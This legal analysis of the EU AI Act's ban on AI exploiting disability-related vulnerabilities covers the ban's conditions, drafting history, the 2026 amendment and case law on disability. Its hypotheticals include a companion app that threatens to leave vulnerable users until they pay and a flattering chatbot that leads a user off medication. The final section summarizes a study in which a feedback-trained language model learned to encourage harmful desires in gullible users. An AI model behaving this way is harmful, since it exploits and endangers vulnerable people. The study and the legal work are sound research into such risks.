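# The EU AI Act's ban on AI that exploits disability: Article 5(1)(b)

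## What Article 5(1)(b) prohibits

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act, a therapeutic chatbot that offers coping strategies to people with mental disabilities may not exploit their limited intellectual capacity to push them into buying expensive medical products. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give this example. The law singles out such cases because, in the Commission's view, people with disabilities can find it harder than others to recognise or resist this kind of influence, as can children, older people and people in a precarious social or economic situation.

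The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the European Parliament and the Council signed it on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Most pose little or no risk, and the Act does not regulate them. Some carry a duty to be open with users. High-risk systems may be sold if they meet a set of requirements; the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating credit among them. Article 5 bans practices that the legislature considered incompatible with values such as human dignity and equality, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. Testing and documentation cannot make these practices lawful. According to *Prohibited practices*, a web page of the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur,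 the use of a high-risk system can itself be a prohibited practice if it meets all the conditions of one of the bans.

### The four conditions

Article 5(1)(b) covers an AI system that "exploits any of the vulnerabilities" that a person or specific group has due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The exploitation must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting the behaviour of that person or of someone in that group, and the distortion must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to them or to somebody else. The European Commission divides this into four conditions, all of which must be met for the ban to apply. A practice outside the ban may still break consumer law, data protection law or some other rule.

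The first condition is that someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not customers pay and whether they get it through the cloud, as a download or inside a physical product. Putting into service includes systems that an organisation builds for itself, so the condition covers a hospital that develops its own therapeutic chatbot and starts to run it. The Act does not define "use", but the European Commission reads it broadly to cover use at any time after release, including any misuse, foreseeable or not. In the Commission's example, which concerns another ban in Article 5, an employer who uses software to infer workers' emotions breaks the law even if the supplier's terms of use forbid it. By the same reasoning, a care company that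 used a general chatbot to exploit its disabled clients could not defend itself by saying that the supplier had forbidden this.

The system must also exploit a vulnerability that comes from one of the three listed grounds, and no other ground counts. The guidelines define exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability in a way that harms the exploited person or others. "Disability" has the same meaning as in EU accessibility law. Point (b) does not require any particular technique, unlike the manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a), which covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, whoever is affected. The Bundesnetzagentur lists such techniques as a condition of point (b) as well, but the wording of point (b) does not support this.

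The exploitation must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, which means affecting it substantially rather than in a minor or trivial way. Because the effect alone is enough, the European Commission concludes that the ban does not necessarily require intent. This matters for systems that learn. For example, a chatbot could find from sales data that certain appeals work well on users with intellectual disabilities, and distort their behaviour without anyone at the company having decided that it should.

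Finally, the harm must be significant, and it may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. It only has to be reasonably likely, so an authority can in principle act against a system before anyone has been hurt. The harm may also fall on a third person, such as someone a user attacks after a chatbot has encouraged violence.

Article 5(1)(b) requires a plausible causal link between the exploitation, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The system must exploit a person's disability in a way that changes what the person does, and that behaviour must lead to the harm. If an AI-controlled prosthetic hand malfunctions and injures its wearer, the ban does not apply, even if the injury is severe, because the device has not exploited the disability or distorted anyone's behaviour. Other branches of law cover that case. The ban is therefore much narrower than a general rule against AI that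 harms disabled people, and anyone who wants to apply it has to prove facts about a person's choices as well as about the product.

### Who must comply

Article 5 prohibits acts without naming who must refrain from them. The European Commission concentrates on providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have it developed, and place it on the market or put it into service under their own name. Deployers use a system under their own authority. A company can be both. If a clinic runs a chatbot, the deployer is the clinic, not the individual nurse who uses the chatbot under the clinic's procedures.

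A provider based outside the EU must comply if it places its system on the EU market. Providers and deployers outside the EU must also comply if people in the EU use the system's output.

The law expects more of parties that have more control over the system. The Commission wants the duties read proportionately, taking into account which party is best placed to prevent the harm. This matters for general-purpose chatbots, which are not designed specifically for disabled users. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento, states that providers of such systems should build in safeguards, restrict certain uses and give instructions that reduce foreseeable prohibited uses, and that deployers must not bypass those safeguards. Article 5 also applies to systems released as open source.

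The Act exempts people who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes from a deployer's obligations. The European Commission does not regard criminal activity as purely personal, so on its reading the exemption would not cover a man who used a chatbot to defraud a disabled relative. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, which lets developers study how a system influences vulnerable users, but the testing exemption does not cover trials in real-world conditions.

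### What changed between 2021 and 2024

The Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act already contained a ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. Parliament and the member states rewrote most of it.

| Element | 2021 proposal | Final text | Effect on the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the distorted behaviour | "in order to" | "objective, or the effect" | Wider |
| Whose vulnerabilities | A specific group | A person or a specific group | Wider |
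| Disability | "physical or mental disability" | "disability" | Wider |
| Other grounds | Age | Age; a specific social or economic situation | Wider |
| Kind of harm | "physical or psychological harm" | Any kind of harm | Wider |
| Degree of harm | No threshold | "significant" | Narrower |
| Probability of harm | "likely" | "reasonably likely" | Unclear |

The change from "in order to" to "objective, or the effect" probably matters most. Under the 2021 wording, an authority would have had to show that the system exploited a vulnerability for the purpose of distorting behaviour. A company could have answered that it only wanted to increase sales or keep users engaged, and internal documents proving otherwise would have been hard to get. Under the final text, the authority can rely on the system's effect on people, whatever the company intended.

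The proposal covered only the vulnerabilities of a specific group, although the victim could be a single person. The final text adds the vulnerabilities of individuals, which fits how current chatbots work. A chatbot that adapts to one user over months may find a weakness that comes from the user's disability but that few others with the same diagnosis share. The final text covers this without any argument about groups. It also shortens "physical or mental disability" to "disability", which removes a possible dispute over whether sensory or intellectual impairments counted.

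The final text covers more kinds of harm than the proposal did, but it requires the harm to be more serious. The proposal covered only physical and psychological harm, so it would not have protected a disabled person whose only loss was their savings. The final text also covers financial loss, as in the example of the therapeutic chatbot and its expensive products. But it requires the harm to be significant, whereas the proposal set no minimum. The guidelines treat temporary discomfort, for example, as too slight. A system that caused a disabled user a few days of distress might have been prohibited under the 2021 draft but probably would not be under the final text.

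The effect of adding "reasonably" to "likely" is less clear. In ordinary English, "reasonably likely" can mean something less than "likely", which would widen the ban. The European Commission ties the phrase to whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and also considers whether it took suitable steps to prevent it. This gives companies a defence that "likely" alone did not spell out. Overall, the negotiations widened the ban, and the main concession that narrowed it was the requirement that the harm be significant.

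### Dates and the 2026 amendment

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force. Companies had no official guidance until the Commission published its guidelines on 4 February. LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act* reported that the Commission had approved the guidelines but not yet formally adopted them. The final version followed in July 2025 and has been available in all the official languages of the EU since 29 July. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the prohibitions became enforceable on 2 August 2025, six months after companies had to start complying.

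The EU has since amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It inserts two bans directly after point (b). Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate imagery of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

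The amendment did not change point (b). Its changes to Article 5 only add text, and the revised article on dates keeps 2 February 2025 for the older bans. The Future of Life Institute's *Prohibited AI Practices*, an annotated copy of the current Article 5, marks points (ba) and (bb) as new and shows point (b) unchanged.

The new bans help clarify the old one because the legislature drafted them in much more detail. A provider that does not intend its system for such imagery is still liable if the system's design makes the imagery a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has failed to install reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer is liable only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the imagery. Neither new ban requires proof that anyone's behaviour changed or that significant harm followed, whereas point (b) requires both. Point (b) also has no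 matching rules on safeguards or on the separate duties of providers and deployers, so companies have to turn to the guidelines for these.

The same amendment postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 5 already applies to a high-risk system that exploits its users' disabilities, even though its provider does not yet have to meet those obligations.

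### The status of the guidelines

Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. The Commission acknowledges this at the outset and adds that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also describes its examples as indicative, since each case needs its own assessment. National authorities and courts apply the Act from day to day, and a national court that is unsure what point (b) means can refer the question to the Court of Justice, whose answer then applies throughout the EU.

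The guidelines still carry some legal weight. Under Article 99 of the Act, member states must take them into account when they put the rules on penalties into effect, and an authority that departed from them would be expected to explain why. But in places the Commission reads point (b) more broadly than its wording. The text refers to harm to "that person or another person". The guidelines add harm to groups of persons, on the grounds that a recital in the Act's preamble mentions groups and that point (b) should be read consistently with the neighbouring ban on manipulation. A company in dispute with a regulator could argue that the legislature left groups out of point (b) deliberately, since the manipulation ban names them expressly, and the Court of Justice would be free to accept that argument.

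## Which disabilities and vulnerabilities are covered

The AI Act does not itself define disability. *Recital 29* of its preamble, on the European Commission's website, gives the word the meaning it has in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), known as the European Accessibility Act, which sets accessibility requirements for products and services such as computers, ticket machines and e-books. Article 3(1) of that directive defines persons with disabilities as people with a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with barriers around them, "may hinder their full and effective participation in society" as equals.

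The definition does not require a diagnosis, an official disability status or a minimum degree of severity. It covers impairments that "may hinder" participation, so it also includes people whom barriers have not yet held back. The European Commission's guidelines omit the word "may", but they are not binding and cannot narrow a definition in legislation.

The directive's wording comes almost unchanged from the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD), which the EU joined in January 2011. Under the CRPD, persons with disabilities "include" people with long-term impairments, which leaves room for others. The directive uses "means" instead, which could matter because it limits the term to those people. The directive's preamble also describes a wider category, "persons with functional limitations", whose impairments may be temporary. The AI Act borrows only the concept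 of disability, so the wider category does not help someone with a broken arm.

The CRPD binds the EU institutions and the member states, but mainly as a guide to interpretation. Under EU case law, the rights in the convention have no direct effect in EU law, and courts cannot test the validity of EU legislation directly against it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities criticised both limits in its *Concluding observations* on the EU (2025). Because of them, a disabled person could not sue a chatbot company under the CRPD alone, but could ask a court to read Article 5(1)(b) in line with it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2013) has required such a reading, as far as possible, for the EU's directive on equal treatment in employment.

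### The link between disability and vulnerability

The guidelines define vulnerability broadly, as a cognitive, emotional, physical or other susceptibility that can affect a person's ability to make informed decisions or otherwise influence their behaviour. But according to the European Commission, the words "due to" mean that the susceptibility must result from the person's belonging to one of the listed groups. If a betting app exploits a deaf man's gambling habit, for example, the disability ground applies only if the habit has something to do with his deafness. A woman with an intellectual disability who lives in extreme poverty may be susceptible on both grounds, and the guidelines treat such a combination as a possible aggravating factor.

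According to Noori (2025), the AI policy officer of the European Disability Forum, a wheelchair user is not necessarily easier for an AI system to deceive than anyone else, so the general ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) usually applies. Point (b) is meant to protect people such as those with an intellectual disability, who may find manipulation harder to recognise even after learning how AI can manipulate people. Noori expects that the manipulation ban will often be the main protection for disabled people.

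The comparison works for deception, but point (b) does not require deception. A wheelchair user might rely on an AI travel assistant because no other service lists which stations have working lifts. If the assistant withheld step-free routes until the user bought an expensive subscription, the user might understand exactly what was happening and still pay. That susceptibility is physical, results from the disability and influences behaviour. The European Commission describes the protected groups as having less capacity to "recognise or resist" exploitation, and this user could recognise it but not resist it. Whether the ban applied would then depend on the other conditions, especially how serious the financial harm was. Noori says only that the manipulation ban "usually" applies to wheelchair users, which leaves room for such a case.

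### Undiagnosed and short-lived conditions

Someone with an undiagnosed intellectual disability or psychiatric condition can fall under the definition, because it depends on the impairment and its effects, not on a doctor's finding, though an undiagnosed condition would be harder to prove. The Court of Justice has taken a similar approach in employment law. In a case about a dismissed worker, it found that obesity is not a disability as such but can amount to one "irrespective of its medical classification", for example if it reduces mobility in a way that prevents the person from working, according to LawEuro's summary (2019). National disability status should not decide the matter either, because the AI Act uses a single EU definition. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities notes that member states assess disability in different ways, so the same person might have official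 status in one country and not in another.

Short episodes of illness are harder to classify. A person in a first psychotic episode may be extremely susceptible to a chatbot that confirms their delusions, but the episode may pass within weeks. The definition requires a long-term impairment but sets no minimum duration. The main rulings on the term come from employment law and apply to the AI Act only by analogy.

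In its Chacón Navas judgment, the Court of Justice distinguished disability from sickness. According to Lexploria's summary, a limitation counts as a disability only if it will probably last for a long time, and a worker does not gain protection merely by falling ill. The Court returned to the question in a case about Mohamed Daouidi, a kitchen assistant in Barcelona. Faegre Drinker's *Can temporary incapacity of an unknown duration constitute a disability* (2016) recounts that he dislocated his elbow at work and told his boss that he could not return immediately. The restaurant then dismissed him, officially for poor performance. Ferri's *Daouidi v Bootes Plus SL and the Concept of ‘Disability’* (2019) describes the case as the Court's first discussion of what "long-term" means under the employment directive.

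The Court ruled that an incapacity is not long-term just because its length is unknown. But according to the text of the ruling in Legal-Island's *Daouidi v Bootes Plus SL* (2016), a court can find it long-term on evidence that there was no clearly defined prognosis of short-term progress at the time of the alleged discrimination, or that the incapacity was likely to last significantly longer before the person recovered. National courts decide this as a question of fact.

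If courts applied the same test to Article 5(1)(b), they would probably look at the person's condition at the time the AI system exploited it. A single depressive episode from which doctors expected a quick recovery would fall outside the disability ground, however severe, but a psychotic episode with no clear prognosis might qualify. People with recurrent depression, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia have a stronger case, because the underlying impairment is long-term even if each episode is short.

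There is a good argument for using the same test, since the Court interpreted "long-term" in the Daouidi case in the light of the CRPD, and the Accessibility Act takes its definition from the same convention. But the employment directive and the AI Act have different purposes. How long an employee will be unfit for work has some relevance to whether a dismissal was discriminatory, but how long a psychosis will last is less relevant to whether a company may exploit it, because a few days can be enough to cause serious harm. The test also seems inconsistent with the third ground in point (b). The European Commission accepts that temporary unemployment or debt problems may count as a specific socio-economic situation, so a person who was out of work for a month could be protected when a person who was psychotic for a month was not.

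*Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Oxford University Press, 2024) lists gamblers, people addicted to social media and patients without disabilities among the groups that point (b) leaves out. It argues that the reference to the Accessibility Act rules out a wider reading of disability. This is convincing for a passing illness but seems too categorical for addiction, since a long-lasting addiction might qualify as a mental impairment and the Accessibility Act's definition neither lists nor excludes particular diagnoses.

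### Loneliness

Loneliness is an important case because it is a common reason to use a companion system (a chatbot or similar product designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant). The European Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely, so in its view loneliness is not "specific" from a socio-economic perspective. Exploiting it may still break the manipulation ban.

That passage of the guidelines deals with the socio-economic ground and does not discuss people who are lonely because of a disability, such as a blind woman who rarely leaves home because the local buses are inaccessible to her. Her isolation results from an impairment and a barrier, which the legal definition of disability combines. An authority could therefore argue that her loneliness is "due to" disability, even though loneliness in general does not count. A company could reply that the guidelines refer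 to vulnerabilities "inherent" to certain people, and that isolation caused by bad bus services is not inherent to anyone. The authority seems to have the better argument, because "inherent" does not appear in Article 5(1)(b) and fits poorly with a definition that includes barriers. The authority would still have to show that her disability caused the loneliness.

### How the guidelines describe disabled people

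The argument about the blind woman reflects an older disagreement about what disability is. The medical model describes it as a problem in the person, to be diagnosed and treated, while the social model describes it as largely the result of barriers in the person's surroundings. EASPD, a European association of disability service providers, includes physical, social, institutional and attitudinal barriers. The CRPD's definition mentions both impairments and barriers, but does not attribute exclusion to the impairment alone.

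The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 repeat that definition and then mostly describe what disabled people lack. The Commission writes of their "limitations and weaknesses" and says that others can influence or exploit them more easily "due to their impairment". Its example of the therapeutic chatbot refers to the "limited intellectual capacities" of people with "mental disabilities". The CRPD rightly lists mental and intellectual impairments separately, since depression or schizophrenia does not make someone intellectually disabled. Noori does not criticise the example but retells it with a chatbot for people with "intellectual disabilities" that exploits their "cognitive vulnerabilities". This version is more consistent, but it changes who the example is about. The original chatbot offers mental health support, and its users might be vulnerable because of despair, anxiety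 or delusions rather than limited understanding.

In March 2025, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities noted "with concern the persistence of the medical model of disability" in the EU, alongside the lack of harmonised disability assessments across member states. It recommended that the EU and its members follow what it calls the human rights model. This is evidence that the medical model persists in European disability policy more widely, but the committee was not commenting on the AI Act or Article 5.

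Some of the guidelines' language is hard to avoid, because a ban on exploiting a susceptibility has to state that the susceptibility exists. Better information does not always remove it. Noori gives the example of a person with a cognitive disability who finds the risks of an AI system much harder to understand even with support and accessible information. But a description based only on weakness could lead an authority to overlook a wheelchair user whose judgement is sound, or to assume that every disabled customer is easy to fool. Article 5(1)(b) is more careful, since it refers to vulnerabilities that people have due to disability and does not call disabled people vulnerable as a class. In a reply to the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, the European Commission's *Including persons with disabilities in the development of new technologies and AI* (2025) does refer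 to "vulnerable groups, including persons with disabilities".

### Whether the law should list vulnerable groups

Some scholars object to the list of groups itself. Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, argue that the Act mostly treats vulnerability as a trait or state of certain people. They find a more promising idea in Article 7, which sets the criteria the Commission uses to add to the list of high-risk systems. One criterion is whether people are vulnerable in relation to the deployer, for example because of the deployer's authority or knowledge. But this criterion guides only the Commission, and people cannot rely on it directly for protection.

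They argue that the Act misses the vulnerability that arises whenever people interact with AI. How vulnerable people become depends on the system's purpose, setting, autonomy, way of communicating and appearance. A therapy chatbot, for instance, can lead users to depend on it emotionally and neglect their human relationships. Teo (2025) likewise argues in *Artificial intelligence, human vulnerability and multi-level resilience* that AI can create new vulnerabilities as well as worsen existing ones.

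Galli and Novelli propose a remedy that needs no amendment. They argue that courts could treat a conversation with a chatbot as a "specific social situation" under point (b), because sociologists and psychologists use "social situation" for an encounter in which people have roles, goals and rules, and a conversation with a chatbot has all three. In its later guidelines, the European Commission instead interprets the phrase as referring to a legal status or to membership of a specific vulnerable social or economic group. The proposal is also too broad. If every conversation with a chatbot were a specific social situation, every user would be in a protected group, and listing age and disability separately would serve little purpose.

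In *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act*, Rebrean and Malgieri (2025) set out to interpret the term. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing how online platforms affect fundamental rights, draws on their work to define vulnerability as a heightened risk to those rights that comes from dependence on a more powerful party. The size of the risk depends on a person's own resilience and the support around them, and vulnerability is "not an inherent deficit". On this definition, the wheelchair user with the travel assistant is vulnerable because there is no other service to turn to. This describes the case better than weakness does, and it is compatible with the guidelines' mention of physical susceptibility. But the definition could not extend point (b) to every risk to a disabled person's rights, because the ban still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

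The philosopher Florencia Luna makes a related criticism. She argues for "layers, not labels", meaning that people are vulnerable to particular things under particular conditions, and that these layers change. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) adopts this view and adds that group labels restrict some people who need no protection and leave out others who do. The first error matters less here because point (b) restricts companies, not disabled people, although a company that feared fines might offer disabled users a worse service. The second matters more, as the example of the person with a short psychotic episode shows. *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (2026) warns that once vulnerability becomes a legal category, officials tend to reduce it to thresholds and checklists.

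Others think the concept of vulnerability has already become too broad. An essay on the website Transformative Private Law argues that if everyone is potentially vulnerable in some way, the term no longer helps a regulator decide who needs more protection. It cites the AI Act's scattered references to vulnerability as an example. According to the essay, the concept is still useful for understanding markets, but inadequate on its own for choosing which groups to protect. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a similar objection from critics who fear that treating vulnerability as universal hides the exploitation that particular groups suffer more than others.

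Legal certainty is also a reason to limit the groups that a ban covers. A paper published by Oxford University Press suggests that Article 5 is narrower than Article 7 because it prohibits conduct outright, so companies must be able to foresee whom it protects. This matters more because breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines. Disability meets this requirement better than "social or economic situation", which the same paper calls "anything but" clear and foreseeable. Point (b) also avoids part of the problem with labels, because an authority must establish membership of a group and then identify the particular vulnerability that the system exploited. People outside the listed groups can rely on the manipulation ban, but there an authority must also prove a prohibited technique and an appreciable loss of the ability to make an informed decision.

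## When a system exploits a disability and causes significant harm

Once an authority has traced a person's vulnerability to a disability, it must still establish exploitation, distorted behaviour and significant harm. The European Commission gives three examples involving disabled people. The therapeutic chatbot that sells expensive medical products might also nudge its users into behaviour that harms them or others. Another system finds women and girls with disabilities online and exploits their impairments to groom them more effectively. A third reads the emotions of people with mental disabilities to support them in daily life, but manipulates them into buying products that promise unrealistic mental health benefits.

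### What counts as exploitation

In all three examples, the system uses a person's impairment to influence them. A system that fails to serve disabled people may also harm them, but it does not use their impairment in this way. For example, a blind customer may miss a payment and owe a fee because his screen reader cannot read his bank's AI assistant. The European Commission therefore says the ban does not cover inaccessible applications.

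It also excludes assistive systems that benefit disabled people when properly designed and used, such as devices for people with visual or hearing impairments, personalised learning and AI-enabled prosthetics. But an authority has to look at how a product uses information about its user, not only at the product's purpose. The assistant that reads emotions would be helpful if it only did what its provider advertised. But the same reading that lets it suggest a rest when a user is anxious could also be used to identify when that user is most likely to buy something.

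Some strong forms of influence remain lawful. The Commission accepts even subliminal techniques in psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation if the treatment follows the law and medical standards and the patient or a legal representative has explicitly consented. Advertising is not exploitative in itself. A company that advertises hearing aids to deaf people uses information about their disability, but that alone does not exploit a weakness.

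### How behaviour must change

The manipulation ban and point (b) both require a material distortion of behaviour, and the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the phrase the same way in both. Only the manipulation ban also requires an appreciable loss of the ability to make an informed decision. According to the Commission, point (b) does not require this because the vulnerabilities of the protected groups already reduce their capacity to make such decisions.

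That explanation suits a user with an intellectual disability better than the wheelchair user who knowingly pays for step-free routes. Yet the missing requirement may matter most to the wheelchair user, because the ban can protect them even when their decision is fully informed. The Commission expressly names this requirement as the one noteworthy difference between the two bans. That should answer a company that might object that the Commission's general account of material distortion, which it also applies to point (b), refers to impaired decisions.

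An authority also needs a standard for normal behaviour. Consumer law uses the average consumer. For manipulation that affects a group, the Commission prefers the average member of the targeted group, but it allows authorities to consider a specific individual when the influence is highly personalised or affects vulnerable people. The individual test seems better for many disabilities, since people with the same diagnosis can differ greatly in what they understand and how much support they have. The authority can act before the behaviour has changed if there is enough evidence that the system is capable of changing it.

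Some AI systems can seriously harm people without influencing their behaviour. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the list of bans, concludes that neither point (a) nor point (b) covers systems that generate sexual deepfakes, because these systems do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. A system that made such images of a disabled woman would therefore fall outside point (b), however serious the harm to her, though a system that groomed her could fall within it. The new bans on intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material now cover the images.

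### When harm is significant

The Act does not define significant harm. The European Commission suggests that authorities consider how severe and intense the harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, and whether smaller effects accumulate. They should also consider how vulnerable the affected people are, since a harm that is minor for most people may be significant for a disabled person.

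Disability can therefore count both in deciding whether the ban protects someone and in deciding how serious the harm is. The two questions can have different answers, so this is not double counting. A man with an intellectual disability may be easy to persuade but have a family that can replace the money he loses. A woman who is much harder to persuade may depend on a small disability benefit and be unable to recover from the same loss.

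Accumulated harm matters particularly for companion systems. One evening spent with a chatbot instead of friends does little harm to a user with depression, but a year of such evenings may leave the user isolated. The Commission gives two examples of companion systems but does not mention disability in either. In one, human-like features and emotional cues make users dependent on the service, encourage addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour or harm to others. In the other, which the Commission treats as lawful, a human-like design makes the system more appealing and its users more engaged but is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency.

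The two designs are almost the same, so a provider cannot tell from the design alone whether its product is lawful. It also needs to know how the product affects users. Knowing the average effect is not enough, because a companion system may be harmless for most people but make a small number of users with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities severely dependent.

In its 2026 review, the European Commission adds only that companion systems and mental support chatbots may fall under either ban if they manipulate people or exploit vulnerabilities in a harmful way. It intends to monitor them closely. The boundary matters because the Act has few other rules for these products. According to the review, most self-help chatbots that are not medical devices do not fit any use on the Act's list of high-risk systems, although those with emotion recognition do. For many of the others, the main duty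 under the Act is to tell users they are talking to an AI system. Data protection law and platform regulation may also apply.

A company can also defend itself by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission recommends explaining the system's limits, giving users control and following industry standards. Companies are not responsible for outside events that they could neither foresee nor control, for example if a user becomes depressed over something in their private life. The provider of an app with millions of users could not convincingly argue that a user's disability is also an outside factor, because it can be confident that some users have an intellectual disability, even if it may not know which ones.

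### Does the system have to target disabled people?

Point (b) covers effects as well as objectives, yet parts of the European Commission's guidelines depend on targeting. Inaccessible applications fall outside the ban because they "do not specifically target" the vulnerabilities of disabled people. When both point (b) and the manipulation ban seem to apply, the Commission tells authorities to look for the dominant aspect of the practice. The manipulation ban takes precedence if the practice works regardless of people's specific vulnerabilities, while point (b) applies if it targets a protected group or aims to exploit its vulnerabilities. A company could infer that an authority has to prove that it planned to target disabled people, which would bring back much of the intent requirement that the legislature removed.

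Two of the Commission's examples about socio-economic situation suggest otherwise. In one, a general chatbot identifies the vulnerabilities and discontent of its migrant users and uses these to push them towards extremist views. The Commission lists this as an example of exploitation, although nobody designed the chatbot for migrants. In the other, a system is accidentally biased against poor people. The bias does not automatically amount to exploitation, but the provider does exploit them if it knows about the unlawful discrimination and the likely significant harm and fails to take corrective measures. Nothing in the wording of point (b) suggests that disability should work differently.

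The best way to reconcile these passages is to understand targeting as something the system does, whether or not anyone planned it. A system targets a disability if it treats a person in a certain way because of a vulnerability that results from the disability. The word "exploits" in point (b) already implies this. On this reading, the ban still excludes the bank's inaccessible assistant but covers a chatbot that has learned to use a disability against its user.

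Some harm to disabled users would still fall outside both bans. Suppose a general chatbot agrees with whatever its users propose. Most users give its agreement little weight, but a man with an intellectual disability takes it for expert advice and stops taking his epilepsy medication. The chatbot treats everyone alike, so point (b) probably does not apply. The manipulation ban applies only if the constant agreement is a manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission does not count incidental manipulative behaviour if the company has taken appropriate precautions, so in that case neither ban would protect him.

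The gap is smaller for careless companies. The Commission describes a well-being chatbot that exploits individual vulnerabilities and leads some users to exercise without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. It considers that the manipulation ban applies even if the provider did not intend this, because the provider took no suitable measures to prevent it. If the provider of the agreeable chatbot did nothing after learning that disabled users were stopping their medication, an authority could use the example of the biased system to argue that point (b) applied.

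How authorities handle such borderline cases will depend partly on how broadly they read the ban. The Commission wants the prohibitions in Article 5 interpreted narrowly, because breaches interfere most with the freedoms of others and carry the highest fines. But it also calls for precaution when vulnerable groups might suffer significant harm and the facts are uncertain. Authorities can do both if they interpret the legal terms narrowly but are cautious about uncertain risks. They would then not apply "exploits" to a chatbot that treats everyone alike, but they could act against a system that uses people's disabilities even if they did not yet know exactly how many people it would harm. The Commission does not draw this distinction itself, but it calls for precaution in its discussion of harm.

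### A companion app and €4,000

In a hypothetical case, a woman with an intellectual disability spends €4,000 of her savings on a companion app over six months. Whenever she hesitates to buy a virtual gift, the companion tells her that it feels unloved and may have to leave. In version A, the company markets the app to people with intellectual disabilities and wrote this appeal for them. In version B, the app is for the general public. It has learned from engagement data that users who write short, simple sentences and often ask for reassurance tend to pay when the companion threatens to leave, so it makes the threat mainly to them.

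| Condition | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone places the system on the market or uses it | Met | Met |
| The system exploits a vulnerability due to disability | Met | Arguable: the app responds to signs that only partly overlap with disability |
| The exploitation materially distorts behaviour | Met if the appeal was meant to, or did, substantially change her spending | Met if the threats substantially changed her spending |
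| Significant harm | Probably met | Probably met, if the provider could have foreseen it |

In version A, the company exploits people with intellectual disabilities by writing an appeal that takes advantage of their difficulty in seeing through the companion's supposed feelings. Marketing the app to them would not be exploitation on its own. A company may sell them a companion app, and some of them may benefit from it.

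Version B depends more on which signs the app responds to. The European Commission accepts that a system can target a protected group through a proxy, such as a postcode that closely correlates with poverty, but not through loosely related data, such as the model of someone's phone. Short sentences fall between these examples, since children and people writing in a second language also use them. The authority's case would be stronger if the combination of signs picked out people with intellectual disabilities much more often than others. But point (b) also protects a single person's vulnerabilities, so it might be enough to show that the app found and used a weakness caused by this woman's disability. If the threat worked only because she was lonely, as anyone might be, the disability ground would not apply.

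The authority would also have to show that the threats substantially changed her spending, for example by comparing it with the months before they began. It would not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted this. The Commission's view is that a system can have an implicit objective that nobody programmed, so version B might satisfy the "objective" part of the test as well as the "effect" part.

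Whether €4,000 is significant would depend on her circumstances. The loss is serious if it was most of her savings and would take her years to replace, and less serious if the company promptly refunded it. The Act sets no minimum amount. In its 2026 review, the European Commission says it wants to see how member states interpret significant financial harm in AI-assisted fraud. Until a common practice develops, two national authorities could reach different conclusions about the same sum. In version B, the number of people affected could also matter, because the app may have taken money from many users in the same way.

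If the authority could not prove the link with disability in version B, it could turn to the manipulation ban. A personalised threat to end a relationship is plausibly a manipulative technique, and the Commission considers that the ban covers techniques a system has learned without any human intending it. The authority would then have to prove that the threats appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision. EU consumer law might be another option, since it does not require significant harm.

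Reports of real incidents often lack the details needed for this analysis. For its 2026 review, the European Commission examined 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025 in an OECD database. For some, it had too little information to tell whether Article 5 applied. A short news summary may mention that a disabled person lost money after using a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot treated that person differently from other users.

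### Can a system learn this without being told?

Version B assumes that an AI system can discover whom to manipulate without being told. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. They repeatedly trained it on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models.

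In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as a wish to take drugs or commit violence. Some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the desire. The researchers called these users "gameable". The background descriptions of gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and did not reward harmful encouragement.

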